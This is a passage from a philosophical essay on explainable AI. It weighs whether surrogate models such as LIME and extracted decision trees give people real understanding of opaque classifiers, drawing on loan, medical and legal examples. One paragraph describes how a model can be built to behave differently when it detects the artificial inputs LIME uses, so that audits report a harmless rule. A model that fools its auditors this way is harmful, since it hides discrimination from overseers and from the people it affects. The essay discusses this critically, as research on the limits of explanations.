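$$\sum_{z} w(z)\,[f(z)-M(z)]^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(M)$$

where $z$ runs over the variations and $w(z)$ is the weight of each.

Suppose the lender refused an applicant with high income and high debt. Two yes-or-no features allow only four possible applications. In this example, each change to her application halves the weight, and 1 stands for approval and 0 for refusal.

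| Application | Weight | Lender's model | Linear model with both features | Linear model with debt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, high debt (her own) | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| High income, low debt | 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Low income, high debt | 0.5 | 0 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Low income, low debt | 0.25 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

In the model with both features, low debt adds 0.67 to the score and high income adds 0.33. If we count scores above 0.5 as approvals, the model matches the lender on all four applications. If LIME is limited to one feature, it keeps debt and gives income a coefficient of zero. The applicant then learns that the lender refused her because of her debt, and that her income was unimportant.

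### Testing the marks of idealization

Fleisher names three benefits of idealization that also help distinguish idealizations from mistakes, and he argues that LIME has all three. One is simplification. A person could work out LIME's linear equation with pen and paper, which nobody could do for a large neural network. But simplicity alone counts for little. Fleisher admits that it is trivial to invent a simple model that is false, and the home-ownership rule is as simple as any. He treats simplicity as evidence only when the model also predicts well and has the other virtues of a good scientific model.

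Another mark is flagging, or showing that a factor doesn't matter by giving it an obviously false value, as the ideal gas model does with the forces between molecules. Fleisher argues that LIME also flags unimportant features, by greying out parts of a photograph or setting coefficients to zero.

His account relies on a competent user who immediately recognizes the falsehood. But a zero next to "income" doesn't strike the loan applicant as absurd, because a lender's model might really ignore income, so she will probably take the zero literally. In one sense she would be right, since the lender refuses everyone with high debt, whatever their income. But suppose she takes an easier, lower-paid job while she pays off the debt. The lender will then refuse her again, this time because of her income.

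The remaining mark is focus on a specific causal pattern. Fleisher's biological example is vampire bats, which share regurgitated blood with bats that failed to find food. Biologists explain this with a model in which two bats play a repeated game, in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real populations are finite and reproduce sexually, and both facts affect how traits spread. The model leaves them out because they would obscure the long-term benefit of returning favours. LIME likewise leaves out large changes to an application and focuses on small ones, which an applicant is more likely to be able to make.

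This is the best of Fleisher's comparisons, but it makes the zeros harder to interpret. The applicant can't tell whether a zero flags a feature that makes no difference or serves to focus attention on other features. In the second case, the feature may make a great difference under changes that LIME gave little weight.

The focus also depends on how near to the applicant's own case LIME looks, a setting she never sees. In the example, each change halved an application's weight, and the coefficients were 0.67 for debt and 0.33 for income. If each change had cut the weight to a tenth, the coefficients would have been 0.91 and 0.09. If all four applications had equal weights, both would have been 0.5. The lender's model is the same in all three cases. A biologist chooses which pattern to study and knows what she removed to see it, whereas the applicant would need someone to tell her the setting.

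LIME works better for people who know what it does. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that was good at telling wolves from huskies, and found that the important parts of the images were patches of snow. In the training photographs, wolves were more often in snow than huskies were. Developers could see that the classifier would fail on other photographs, and could test this on a few.

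Fleisher concedes that different methods can disagree about which features mattered to the same decision, and that people can manipulate some of them. He says successful uses "may (or may not) be relatively rare at the moment" and insists only that there is no objection in principle. But his third premise contains the word "probably". If successful uses are rare, a surrogate picked at random probably doesn't provide much understanding, and the premise could be true of current methods. Fleisher's argument shows that a surrogate can misrepresent its target and still be useful, but people need some way to tell which surrogates are useful.

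### Sullivan's tests

In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) tries to distinguish distortions that should be removed from a model from those that can stay. Her first example is a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms spread much further. This put too much of the blame on farmers, and the modellers later removed the limit. The ideal gas law is also false, but physicists still use it. Sullivan wants researchers to ask which kind of distortion each surrogate contains.

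SIDEs ("Separating Idealization from Deceptive 'Explanations'") is a procedure that starts with the purpose of an explanation. The researcher then identifies a type of idealization that suits the purpose, along with the ideals behind it, and turns those ideals into testable rules. Finally, she checks that the explanation people receive fits the purpose and makes its limits clear. An idealization fails if it falls short at any stage or if the stages don't fit together.

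For her own analysis, Sullivan assumes that surrogates aim at what Strevens requires of idealizations, which is to distort only factors that make no difference. She proposes three rules for testing this:

- **Map:** the surrogate gives the same output as the target model for every input, so $M(x) = f(x)$ for all $x$.
- **Elimination:** if we remove any of the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant from the target model's input, the target model's decision stays the same.
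- **Prob:** one of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold $t$.

Sullivan doesn't specify how to remove a feature. One way is to change its value and see whether the decision changes. The table applies the first two rules to the lender's surrogates, using the same 1,000 applicants as before. The right-hand column gives the share of applicants whose decision would stay the same under any change to the features the surrogate leaves out.

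| Surrogate | Map: same decision | Elimination: omitted features make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if income is high | 95% | 50% |
| Approve if debt is low | 95% | 50% |
| Approve if the applicant owns a home | 95% | 0% |
| Approve if income is high and debt is low | 100% | 100% |

Only the rule with two conditions passes map. All four rules pass the probabilistic version of map at a 90% threshold, including the home-ownership rule. Elimination is much better at catching that rule, which omits both features the lender uses. Even an applicant with low income and high debt, whom no single change would help, would get the loan if both changed.

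Elimination also has a gap, because it tests only the features that a surrogate leaves out. The linear surrogate with the deduction for group B leaves nothing out, so it passes automatically. It also passes map on everyone in that population, and fails only if the test includes people with other combinations of group and arrests. A surrogate can therefore pass both rules on the available records and still wrongly imply that the target model uses race, which is the mistake that Rudin attributes to ProPublica. Researchers would also have to check that each feature the surrogate uses makes a difference to the target.

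Sullivan thinks current methods run a considerable risk of failing. In one comparison she cites, the best local method agreed with the target model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination directly, but there is reason to doubt that the methods would pass one. Slack and colleagues built classifiers for which LIME and a similar method, SHAP, failed to report the most important feature. This worked because LIME's variations often look unlike real cases. A dishonest lender could use a model that relies on race for real applicants but switches to a harmless rule whenever the input looks artificial, and LIME would report the harmless rule.

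Her verdict is qualitative, and it depends on the assumption that surrogates should distort only what makes no difference. Fleisher took his account of understanding mainly from Potochnik, who also allows a model to leave out factors that make a difference if they aren't part of the pattern of interest. By that standard, a surrogate could fail elimination and still be a good idealization, as long as people know which pattern it is meant to display.

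Sullivan herself says that a surrogate that fails as one kind of idealization may still succeed as another. Chemists use two models of molecular bonds that rest on incompatible assumptions, because each captures something the other misses. Developers could likewise compare several explanations of the same decision. This would also make manipulation harder, since attacks designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. But somebody has to decide what to believe when the explanations conflict, and Sullivan cites evidence that several explanations at once can overwhelm users. She thinks the approach may suit engineers who audit a model better than it suits the people the model affects.

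### How the purpose changes the verdict

The refused applicant might want to know why the lender refused her or how to get a loan. LIME's one-feature answer, that debt mattered and income didn't, explains the refusal. It passes elimination because her debt was enough for a refusal at any income. But it is bad advice if she plans to pay off the debt, because the lender will then approve her only if her income stays high.

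Advice about how to reverse a decision, known as recourse, can also leave out things that an explanation of the decision must include. Suppose another lender's model refuses a woman mainly because of her sex, but would approve her if she halved her debt. "Halve your debt" is feasible advice, but it conceals discrimination if the lender gives it as the reason for refusing her. Sullivan regards the omission as acceptable only if the lender makes clear that it is giving a recommendation and not the reason for the decision.

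Recourse also has to account for how features affect one another in real life. If a model treats income and time in the current job as separate inputs, a surrogate that does the same can describe the model correctly but still lead to bad advice. An applicant who is advised to earn more may do so by changing employers, which resets her time in the job to zero.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people affected by some automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the information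 the GDPR requires. The court that had to enforce this ruling asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the firm must do in practice.

The Court answered in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell her how far changes in her data would have changed the result. If the firm believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

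Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether the explanations required under the GDPR had to be accurate or faithful to the underlying model. The words "actually applied" largely settle that. A lender who gave applicants the home-ownership rule would be naming data that its model never used, and 95% fidelity would presumably be no defence. But the Court also wants an explanation that ordinary people can follow, which rules out simply publishing a forest of 1,000 trees.

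The lender in the example can meet both demands. It could write to the applicant: "We used your income and your debt. We refused you because your debt is high. With low debt and your present income, we would have approved you." Every sentence is true of the lender's own model, and the lender can confirm the last one by running that model on the changed application. For medicine, Babic and colleagues similarly recommend letting people request a system's outputs for variations of the inputs. The lender doesn't need a surrogate for this, although one could help it decide which variations to try if the model had hundreds of features.

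Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many that score people's credit, and that significantly and adversely affect someone. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The phrase "main elements" seems to leave some room for a simplified account, but a feature the system never used could hardly be one of them.

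## Understanding as the ability to use and predict a model

Páez thinks other people can check whether a person understands an opaque model, because she shows it by using the model successfully and by correctly inferring what it would do in other cases. If understanding were only a private feeling, nobody could check whether Dun & Bradstreet had met the Court of Justice's demand that the phone operator's customer be able to understand how the firm used her data.

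### Páez's account

Philosophers distinguish understanding why one particular thing happened, such as a refusal, from understanding a thing or subject as a whole, which they call objectual understanding. Linda Zagzebski describes objectual understanding as grasping how parts relate to each other and to the whole, and thinks a map or diagram can convey it as well as sentences can. In Stephen Grimm's example, someone who understands the New York subway knows how its elements depend on one another, so she can presumably find another way home when a line closes. Páez thinks a surrogate tree gives people this sort of understanding of a target model, because the tree shows the main features and how they combine.

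Páez draws on several philosophers of science to make the vague notion of "grasping" testable. Petri Ylikoski calls understanding a behavioural concept, meaning that we judge whether someone understands by what she can do rather than by guessing at her mental images. Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski hold that someone who understands a thing can tell what would have happened if conditions had been different, and how to bring about a desired change. De Regt's emphasis on skill fits this view, and Páez adds that people can also show understanding by repairing a system, profiting from it or gaming it.

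He sets two conditions on the person. She must recognise the target model's main features and grasp how it turns inputs into outputs. She must also be able to use everyday or expert knowledge to match the inputs, the outputs and the mapping between them to things and processes in the real setting.

The diabetes tree shows why the second condition is needed. For one group of patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree rates patients as low risk if their records contain any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and as high risk otherwise. These diagnoses have no known connection with diabetes. A physician whom Bastani and colleagues interviewed suggested that patients with such a diagnosis had probably seen a doctor in the past year, who might already have acted to lower their risk. A reader without that medical knowledge could follow this part of the tree correctly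 and still not know why those diagnoses would indicate lower risk.

As noted earlier, the surrogate must approximate the target reasonably well, and user tests must confirm that people can understand it. Páez calls the resulting understanding non-factive because the tree isn't a true description of the forest. The tree only has to be "true enough", in Elgin's phrase.

A behavioural test of understanding must require people to answer without consulting the model. If the nurse has never seen the tree but has the forest running on her laptop, she can answer any what-if question about the forest perfectly by typing in the case, but this doesn't mean that she understands it.

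### Different abilities for different people

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, also identify understanding by what people can do. They describe six clusters of abilities rather than singling out what-if reasoning, and illustrate them with an invented system that ranks job applicants.

| Ability | What the person can do | Example |
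|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Tell what an output stands for | The hiring manager sees that the system ranks April tenth |
| Assessing | Judge whether an output is adequate | April judges whether her rejection was appropriate |
| Predicting | Anticipate what the system will do | A consultant foresees that the system will rank April highly |
| Intervening | Change an input or the system to reach a goal | April adds information that she knows to be influential |
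| Explaining | Describe causes, or parts and how they interact | The manager tells April which features lowered her rank |
| Designing | Specify the parts of a system that meets given requirements | A developer builds a fair and accurate system |

The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but the order isn't strict. Someone who can explain how the system works might still be unable to assess whether a ranking was appropriate, because they don't know enough about hiring. This is much like meeting only the first of Páez's conditions on the person. Which abilities matter depends on the purpose. April needs to assess a single rejection, while an auditor has to assess the system's overall behaviour and predict whether it will stay fair.

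One objection is that abilities are not necessary for understanding, since a person might understand a system but lack the words to explain it. Speith and colleagues grant that abilities may not capture the concept completely, but they want a working account that researchers can test rather than a definition. Another objection is that abilities are not sufficient, because people can parrot an explanation or make a lucky guess. The nurse who memorized the diabetes tree could be parroting. Speith and colleagues reply that parroting isn't really explaining, and that researchers can detect it by asking people to rephrase an explanation or make predictions for a range of new cases. They also rule out relying on people's own reports of how well they understand.

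Speith and colleagues define designing more strictly than Páez does. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez counts designing a surrogate as evidence that the designer understands the target. But a developer can run a program that extracts a decision tree from a random forest and never look at the tree. Speith and colleagues deny that training a neural network counts as designing, because the developer doesn't specify how the network works. By the same reasoning, a developer who lets a program write the tree hasn't designed it.

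### Whether correct inferences require a true surrogate

Páez's requirement that inferences be correct creates a difficulty for his account. If the nurse must use the tree to draw correct inferences about the forest, the tree must represent the forest accurately. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski accept this consequence and hold that understanding is factive. Páez disagrees, arguing that many what-if claims can't be verified and rest on theories that nobody can confirm beyond doubt. He prefers De Regt's standard, which requires intelligible theories and consistent inferences that fit the observations.

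This worry is sensible in climate science, where nobody can rerun the twentieth century without coal, but much less so for software. Anyone with access to the lender's model can lower the debt on an application and run the model again, so what-if claims about its outputs are unusually easy to check. And a surrogate that fitted every output the lender's model could give would be true of that model at the computational level, which is the only level Páez wants surrogates to describe.

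*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Páez, discusses Duncan Pritchard's case of a man who blames vandals for a house fire that faulty wiring caused. Pritchard concludes that the man doesn't understand why his house burned down, so understanding-why must be factive, meaning that it requires a true explanation. Páez responds with the case of an engineer who investigates a collapsed bridge using Newtonian physics. The engineer can surely understand the collapse, even though Newtonian physics is strictly false. Both verdicts seem right, and the difference is in how well each explanation answers what-if questions. Newtonian physics gives almost exactly the right answer about whether thicker beams would have held, while the vandalism story wrongly implies that a night watchman would have saved the house.

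The home-ownership rule is similar to the vandalism story. It seems to meet both of Páez's conditions on a surrogate, since 95% fidelity sounds like a reasonable approximation and the rule is simple enough to pass a user test. Yet a person who relied on it would wrongly expect every applicant's result to depend on owning a home. Meeting the conditions therefore doesn't guarantee that a surrogate can give people the abilities Páez requires of them.

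Páez could fix this by requiring the surrogate to give mostly correct answers to the what-if questions its users will ask. This modest truth requirement applies to the conclusions people draw, not to the tree as a description of how the forest computes. It would then matter less whether we call the understanding factive. Páez could still say that the tree is false in many ways. Sullivan and Khalifa, who attribute the value of idealized models to their true parts, could reply that the nurse understands the forest only as far as the tree leads her to truths about it. These positions don't seem to differ on any practical question.

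### Predicting the surrogate and predicting the target

The nurse can make mistakes about the tree, and the tree can differ from the forest. Let $s$ be the share of patients for whom she correctly predicts the tree's output, and $\varphi$ the tree's fidelity on the same patients. With two labels, the share $t$ for whom she correctly predicts the forest satisfies

$$s + \varphi - 1 \;\le\; t \;\le\; 1 - |s - \varphi|$$

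If she is right about the tree for 90% of patients and the tree agrees with the forest on 95%, she predicts the forest correctly for between 85% and 95%. She reaches 95% only if she misreads the tree for every patient on whom the tree and forest disagree, so that the two errors cancel out. What-if questions can widen the gap between knowing a surrogate and knowing its target. Someone who fully understands the rule "approve if income is high" predicts 95% of the lender's decisions but only half of the effects of a change in debt.

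The user study by Bastani and colleagues mainly measured how well people understood the surrogate. The 46 graduate students answered five questions about the 31-node diabetes tree and five about a rule list extracted from the same forest, with instructions to skip any they couldn't answer in a minute or two. The questions included how the model would classify otherwise healthy patients over a certain age, and which group of patients a programme to help smokers quit should target.

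The students did as well or better with the tree, although it was much larger than the list, and the difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.02$). One question about the list required them to see that only its first three lines mattered for patients on arthritis medication, and 65% answered correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. A rule in a list applies only if none of the earlier ones does, and this is easy to lose track of. The comparison is imperfect because Bastani and colleagues had to adapt the questions and answers to each model. In a second test, which had three questions about the pole-balancing controller, the tree's advantage was not statistically significant.

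The diabetes questions asked what was true "according to the decision tree" or "according to the rule list". A student with a perfect score had therefore shown that she understood the tree. To find out whether the same answers held for the forest, Bastani and colleagues ran a separate check without the students. For a what-if question, such as whether quitting smoking would lower the risk rating of smokers aged 41 or over, they calculated whether

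$$\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid C, \text{do}(C')] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid C] \;\le\; 0$$

Here $C$ describes the group and $\text{do}(C')$ means setting smoking to "no" for everyone in it. The formula compares the forest's average rating after the change with its average rating before. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four questions that could be checked this way, and the rule list's matched on three.

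This is the right kind of check, because it tests what-if answers against the target itself. But four questions are very few, and a change that lowers a group's average rating may not change the rating of a particular patient in it. Nobody asked the students to predict the forest, so the study also doesn't show how well they could have done so.

### What people can do with simple models

Earlier experiments gave different results about which kind of simple model works best. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) gave 51 graduate business students credit-scoring problems. Páez reports that the students were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with trees or rules. In the same year, Allahyari and Lavesson found that 100 non-experts considered trees more understandable than rule lists, though what people find understandable may differ from what they can use.

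A much larger set of experiments tested the effect of simplicity itself. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 3,800 participants to models that gave identical outputs and differed only in how many features they used and whether participants could see inside them. People who could see inside a model with few features were better at predicting its outputs. This supports the case for toy surrogates, since predicting outputs is a large part of what Páez means by understanding.

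However, participants with clear models were no better at following them when that would have helped. Seeing inside the model also made people less able to notice and correct a sizable mistake it made, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. In the terms of Speith and colleagues, transparency helped people predict the model but made them worse at assessing it. These experiments give some reason to doubt Páez's hope that simple explanations will help people learn a model's limitations and adjust their confidence in it.

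These results may even make surrogates look more useful than they are. The participants saw the model that produced the predictions, so fidelity was not an issue. A person with a surrogate could have the same trouble spotting mistakes and would also be exposed to any errors in the surrogate.

Explanations of single outputs can have a similar effect. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, with over 1,500 participants, in which people who saw an explanation for each recommendation were more likely to accept it even when it was wrong. It also cites a 2024 survey of user studies by Rong and colleagues, in which the results were often inconsistent across trust, usability, understanding and the joint performance of people and systems. A hospital therefore can't assume that a tree will improve its nurses'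 decisions just because they find it easy to use.

### Feeling that one understands

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overestimate how well they understand everyday objects such as zippers and bicycles, and become much less confident once they have to explain in detail how the objects work. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) lists it among the ways in which explanations can fail or mislead. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a similar result for machine learning by Chromik and colleagues. After seeing explanations of a system, users felt that they understood its behaviour, but they did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

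Toy surrogates seem especially likely to produce this illusion. The nurse who has learned the diabetes tree understands it and could explain it in full detail, so asking her to do so would not shake her confidence the way explaining zippers shook people's confidence. But she may mistakenly think she understands the forest as well. To reveal that mistake, someone would have to ask her to predict the forest's output for patients on whom the two models differ.

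Perfect fidelity doesn't prevent misreading either. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports an online study of 200 people who saw explanations that were faithful to the model, including pictures of its structure, measures of feature importance and statements about what would have changed an output. People misread them by drawing conclusions about matters that the explanations left open. For example, a rejected loan applicant who is correctly told that she would have been approved with less debt might conclude that the lender approves everyone with low debt. User tests for surrogates should therefore include some questions where the right answer is "can't tell from the surrogate".

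### Whether a global grasp has to come first

Páez also argues that people need a global understanding of a model, through a global surrogate or some other route, before they can understand any single decision it makes. His premise is that someone can know why something happened without understanding why. His 2019 paper gives the example of a man who has heard on television that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth. The man knows why the Earth is warming, but he can't work out what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa, because he knows nothing about how the atmosphere works. Páez concludes that understanding one fact requires some understanding of the system it belongs to.

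Páez thinks local methods don't provide this. LIME and similar methods identify features that mattered to one output, and users who vary the inputs themselves collect "piecemeal correlations" that they can't generalize in any obvious way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations of roughly this form: the lender refused you because your debt was high, and would have approved you if it had been low and everything else the same. Páez objects that this shows the applicant how to change the output but not why it would change. There are also many such changes, and no principled way to decide which is closest to her actual case. With a decision tree, she can follow any other branch and see where it leads.

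Páez also cites experiments. In a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues, as he describes it, participants who received only counterfactual explanations of a system's advice were no better at identifying the decisive factor or predicting the advice in new situations than participants who received no explanation. Rules helped participants identify the decisive factor but not predict new advice. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) found that rules taken from decision trees led to better understanding and more trust than counterfactual explanations. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that maps of the important regions in an image did very little to help people predict a network's output for other images.

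These studies are good evidence that a few local explanations don't give people a global understanding. Páez's argument depends on the converse, that people can't understand one decision without a global understanding, and testing predictions for new cases has little bearing on that. The finding about the decisive factor is more relevant and favours rules. But the rules did not improve people's predictions in new situations, and Páez himself takes the ability to make such predictions to show objectual understanding.

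Páez's complaint about varying the inputs is also weaker than it looks. In the 2019 paper, he says that users who do this can only form generalizations "with a very weak inductive base". But the program that extracted the diabetes tree also learned about the forest only by varying the inputs and generalizing from the outputs. It did so more systematically than a person would, as Páez says of global explanations in general. Earlier in the paper, he himself describes adjusting an input and watching the effects as a way of beginning to understand a system.

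The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes an experiment in which 199 online participants worked with an algorithm for graduate admissions. Participants who used an interactive interface understood the algorithm better than those who used a static one. The survey warns, however, that interactive explanations don't always help.

A person can understand one decision without understanding the whole model. Suppose a second lender automatically refuses anyone with an unpaid court debt and passes all other applications to a forest of 1,000 trees. A clerk explains the court-debt rule to a woman it excluded. She can work out that the lender would still have refused her with twice the income, a different job or no other debts. If she asks what would have happened without the court debt, the clerk can run the forest on her application and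 tell her that the lender would have approved her. By Páez's own test of what-if questions, she understands why the lender refused her, but she does not know how the forest classifies other applicants.

Páez could answer that the woman does grasp part of the system, since she knows the automatic rule and knows that it comes before the forest. That is true, and she needs this knowledge. If the clerk had told her only that she would have been approved without the court debt, she couldn't have answered the question about her income. Stefan Buijsman, whom Páez quotes, similarly writes that a counterfactual helps only if it suggests "a reasonable generalization". But the generalization can be limited to cases like hers. In 2019, Páez asked for "a global or at least a local objectual understanding" of a model, and the woman has the local kind. Her case contradicts Páez's later, stronger claim that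 a global understanding must come first.

April's case is similar. If she suspects that the hiring system ranked her tenth because she is a woman, someone with access can change the entry for her sex and run the system again. If her rank rises, she knows, without using a tree, that the entry made a difference. If it stays the same, she can't yet rule out discrimination, because other entries, such as a gap in employment after having a child, may indirectly reveal her sex. A global surrogate could then help by suggesting which entries to test next.

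A global picture of a model can sometimes mislead people about individual cases. When the diabetes tree and the forest disagree about a patient, a nurse who reasons from the tree will explain a rating that the forest never gave. She has to run the forest on that patient to discover the disagreement, and then on variations of the patient's record to find out what affected the forest's rating.

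## From understanding the model to understanding the world

A nurse who edits a patient's record and runs the forest again learns what affects the forest's rating, but not yet what affects the patient's chance of developing diabetes. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes between understanding how a model works and using the model to understand a phenomenon. A surrogate simplifies the target model, which itself simplifies the world, so there are two simplifications to check, and a surrogate that is right about the target model can still badly mislead people about the world.

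### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large medical project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But the project rejected the neural networks as too risky to use on real patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

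The warning came from another program in the project, which learned readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the rule reflected a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. (Caruana and colleagues state this as fact. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, which describes the same project, it is only what the doctors thought probable.)

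Some invented figures show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose that 11% of other patients die, that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care, and that 25% of them would die if the hospital sent them home:

$$\Pr(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = 0.05 \qquad \Pr(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, \text{do}(\text{send home})) = 0.25$$

A model trained on the records learns the first probability, but the decision to admit a patient depends on the second. If a hospital trusted the model and sent 1,000 asthmatic patients home, about 250 would die instead of 50.

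The asthma rule was not a surrogate, because nobody in the project extracted it from a neural network. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned the pattern too, though in slides Caruana (2017) writes "probably". If they had, a faithful surrogate tree would rate asthmatic patients as low risk. It would describe the network correctly, with fidelity of up to 100%, but a doctor who took it as medical advice would send home people who urgently needed treatment. Testing the network's accuracy on held-out records would not reveal the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care.

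An unfaithful tree could be even worse. If it rated asthmatic patients as high risk, doctors would find it reassuring, while the network kept recommending that the hospital send those patients home. The tree with the dangerous rule is more useful because a doctor can read the rule and object to it.

Correcting the tree would not correct the network, though. The project's logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but its developers could change the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive. They could also repair the networks, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients. They decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with them. For example, pregnant women might also receive especially aggressive treatment, and a network might learn from their records that pregnancy lowers the risk.

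Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets and tested it on the other 4,352. The model adds up separate risk scores for 46 features and ten pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

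None of the 46 features records the care patients received in hospital. Whether this omission matters depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022) says a pneumonia model with the same asthma pattern is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die under the usual care, and for that purpose the pattern is correct.

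### Link uncertainty

Sullivan uses the term link uncertainty for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is about. Schelling's segregation model had high link uncertainty until researchers tested whether people's preferences about their neighbours affect where they actually move. She claims that link uncertainty, not opacity, is the main limit on what people can understand about a phenomenon from a machine learning model.

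Sullivan begins with cases where ignorance about a model is harmless. A climate model might have to calculate factorials, such as $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1$, and there are different ways to do this. A climate scientist doesn't need to know which one the program uses. Ignorance of everything except a model's inputs and outputs would be a serious obstacle, but she denies that neural networks are this opaque. Developers know how they trained their networks and can find out roughly which parts of an input mattered.

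Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- **Skin cancer.** One network classifies photographs of moles. There is already extensive evidence connecting the appearance of a mole with melanoma, so doctors can use the network to understand why some moles need a biopsy. This applies mainly to white skin, because most of the training photographs showed white skin.
- **Hospital records.** Deep Patient predicts 78 medical problems from patients' records. It was unexpectedly poor at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the tests does little to distinguish one patient from another. The network therefore seems to rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, and its correlations need further research.
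- **Faces.** Another network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it told them apart 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that exposure to hormones before birth influences sexual orientation. But the network also relied on grooming and on how people take profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

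People can learn a lot about melanoma from the first network, but nothing about the origins of sexual orientation from the last. Since the networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that the difference must come from the evidence linking them to the world.

### Whether opacity matters as well

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that this comparison shows only that evidence matters. Three plants that get equally little water may grow differently because one gets more light, but this doesn't show that water is unimportant.

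They also reject the comparison with factorials. A climate scientist knows what a factorial is, no matter how the program calculates it. Nobody has a similarly short description of what a network does when it recognizes handwritten digits. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are $2^{784}$ possible inputs, or about $10^{236}$, so nobody could list the right answer for each one either.

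Räz and Beisbart add that researchers don't fully understand why neural networks work on new cases. Networks can memorize training images even after researchers shuffle the labels at random, so it is puzzling that the same kinds of network, trained on the correct labels, learn something that also applies to other images. Without an explanation, researchers can't rule out that a network's success depends on misleading correlations, as in the pneumonia case. Räz and Beisbart accept that an opaque network can suggest hypotheses and give people some grasp of a subject, but they deny that it can give much understanding of why something happens.

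A model can also predict well without capturing what produces the result. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, discuss AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes proteins fold into. It can accurately predict the fold of a single haemoglobin chain, although in nature the chain never has that shape without binding a smaller molecule called heme. AlphaFold 2 has learned the results of folding but not the physical process that leads to them.

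The pneumonia case gives each side some support. The asthma rule was perfectly readable, but studying it further could not have revealed why asthmatic patients survived. The doctors needed to know how hospitals treated these patients. Sullivan is therefore right that people need evidence from outside the model, however transparent it is. But the doctors only thought of this evidence because they had read the rule. If the project had used only opaque networks, it would have had just as much link uncertainty, and nobody would have known to ask about asthma. Räz and Beisbart are probably right that understanding a model and reducing link uncertainty are not independent tasks.

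A surrogate can help with both by suggesting what to investigate. García Carrillo (2026), in *Desde la caja negra a la comprensión*, proposes using explanation methods to find features that affect a model's output. Researchers would then use theory to predict what would happen if someone changed one of those features in the real world, and test the prediction. If the phenomenon doesn't respond, they should discard the feature as a mere statistical pattern. If it does, the link is stronger, even if the result contradicts the theory.

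Such a test is not always possible. To test the asthma rule directly, a hospital would have to send randomly chosen asthmatic patients home. Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change patients' care to collect better data. Doctors then have to rely on indirect evidence, and some link uncertainty may remain even with a perfect surrogate.

### Machine learning models as toy models

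In her later work, Sullivan argues that machine learning models used in science function as highly idealized toy models. Although many of them are enormous, they resemble toy models in that they are about real phenomena and distort those phenomena. The melanoma network, for example, works on photographs reduced to 299 by 299 pixels. The simplest neural networks treat their inputs as causally independent, even when researchers know that some inputs affect others.

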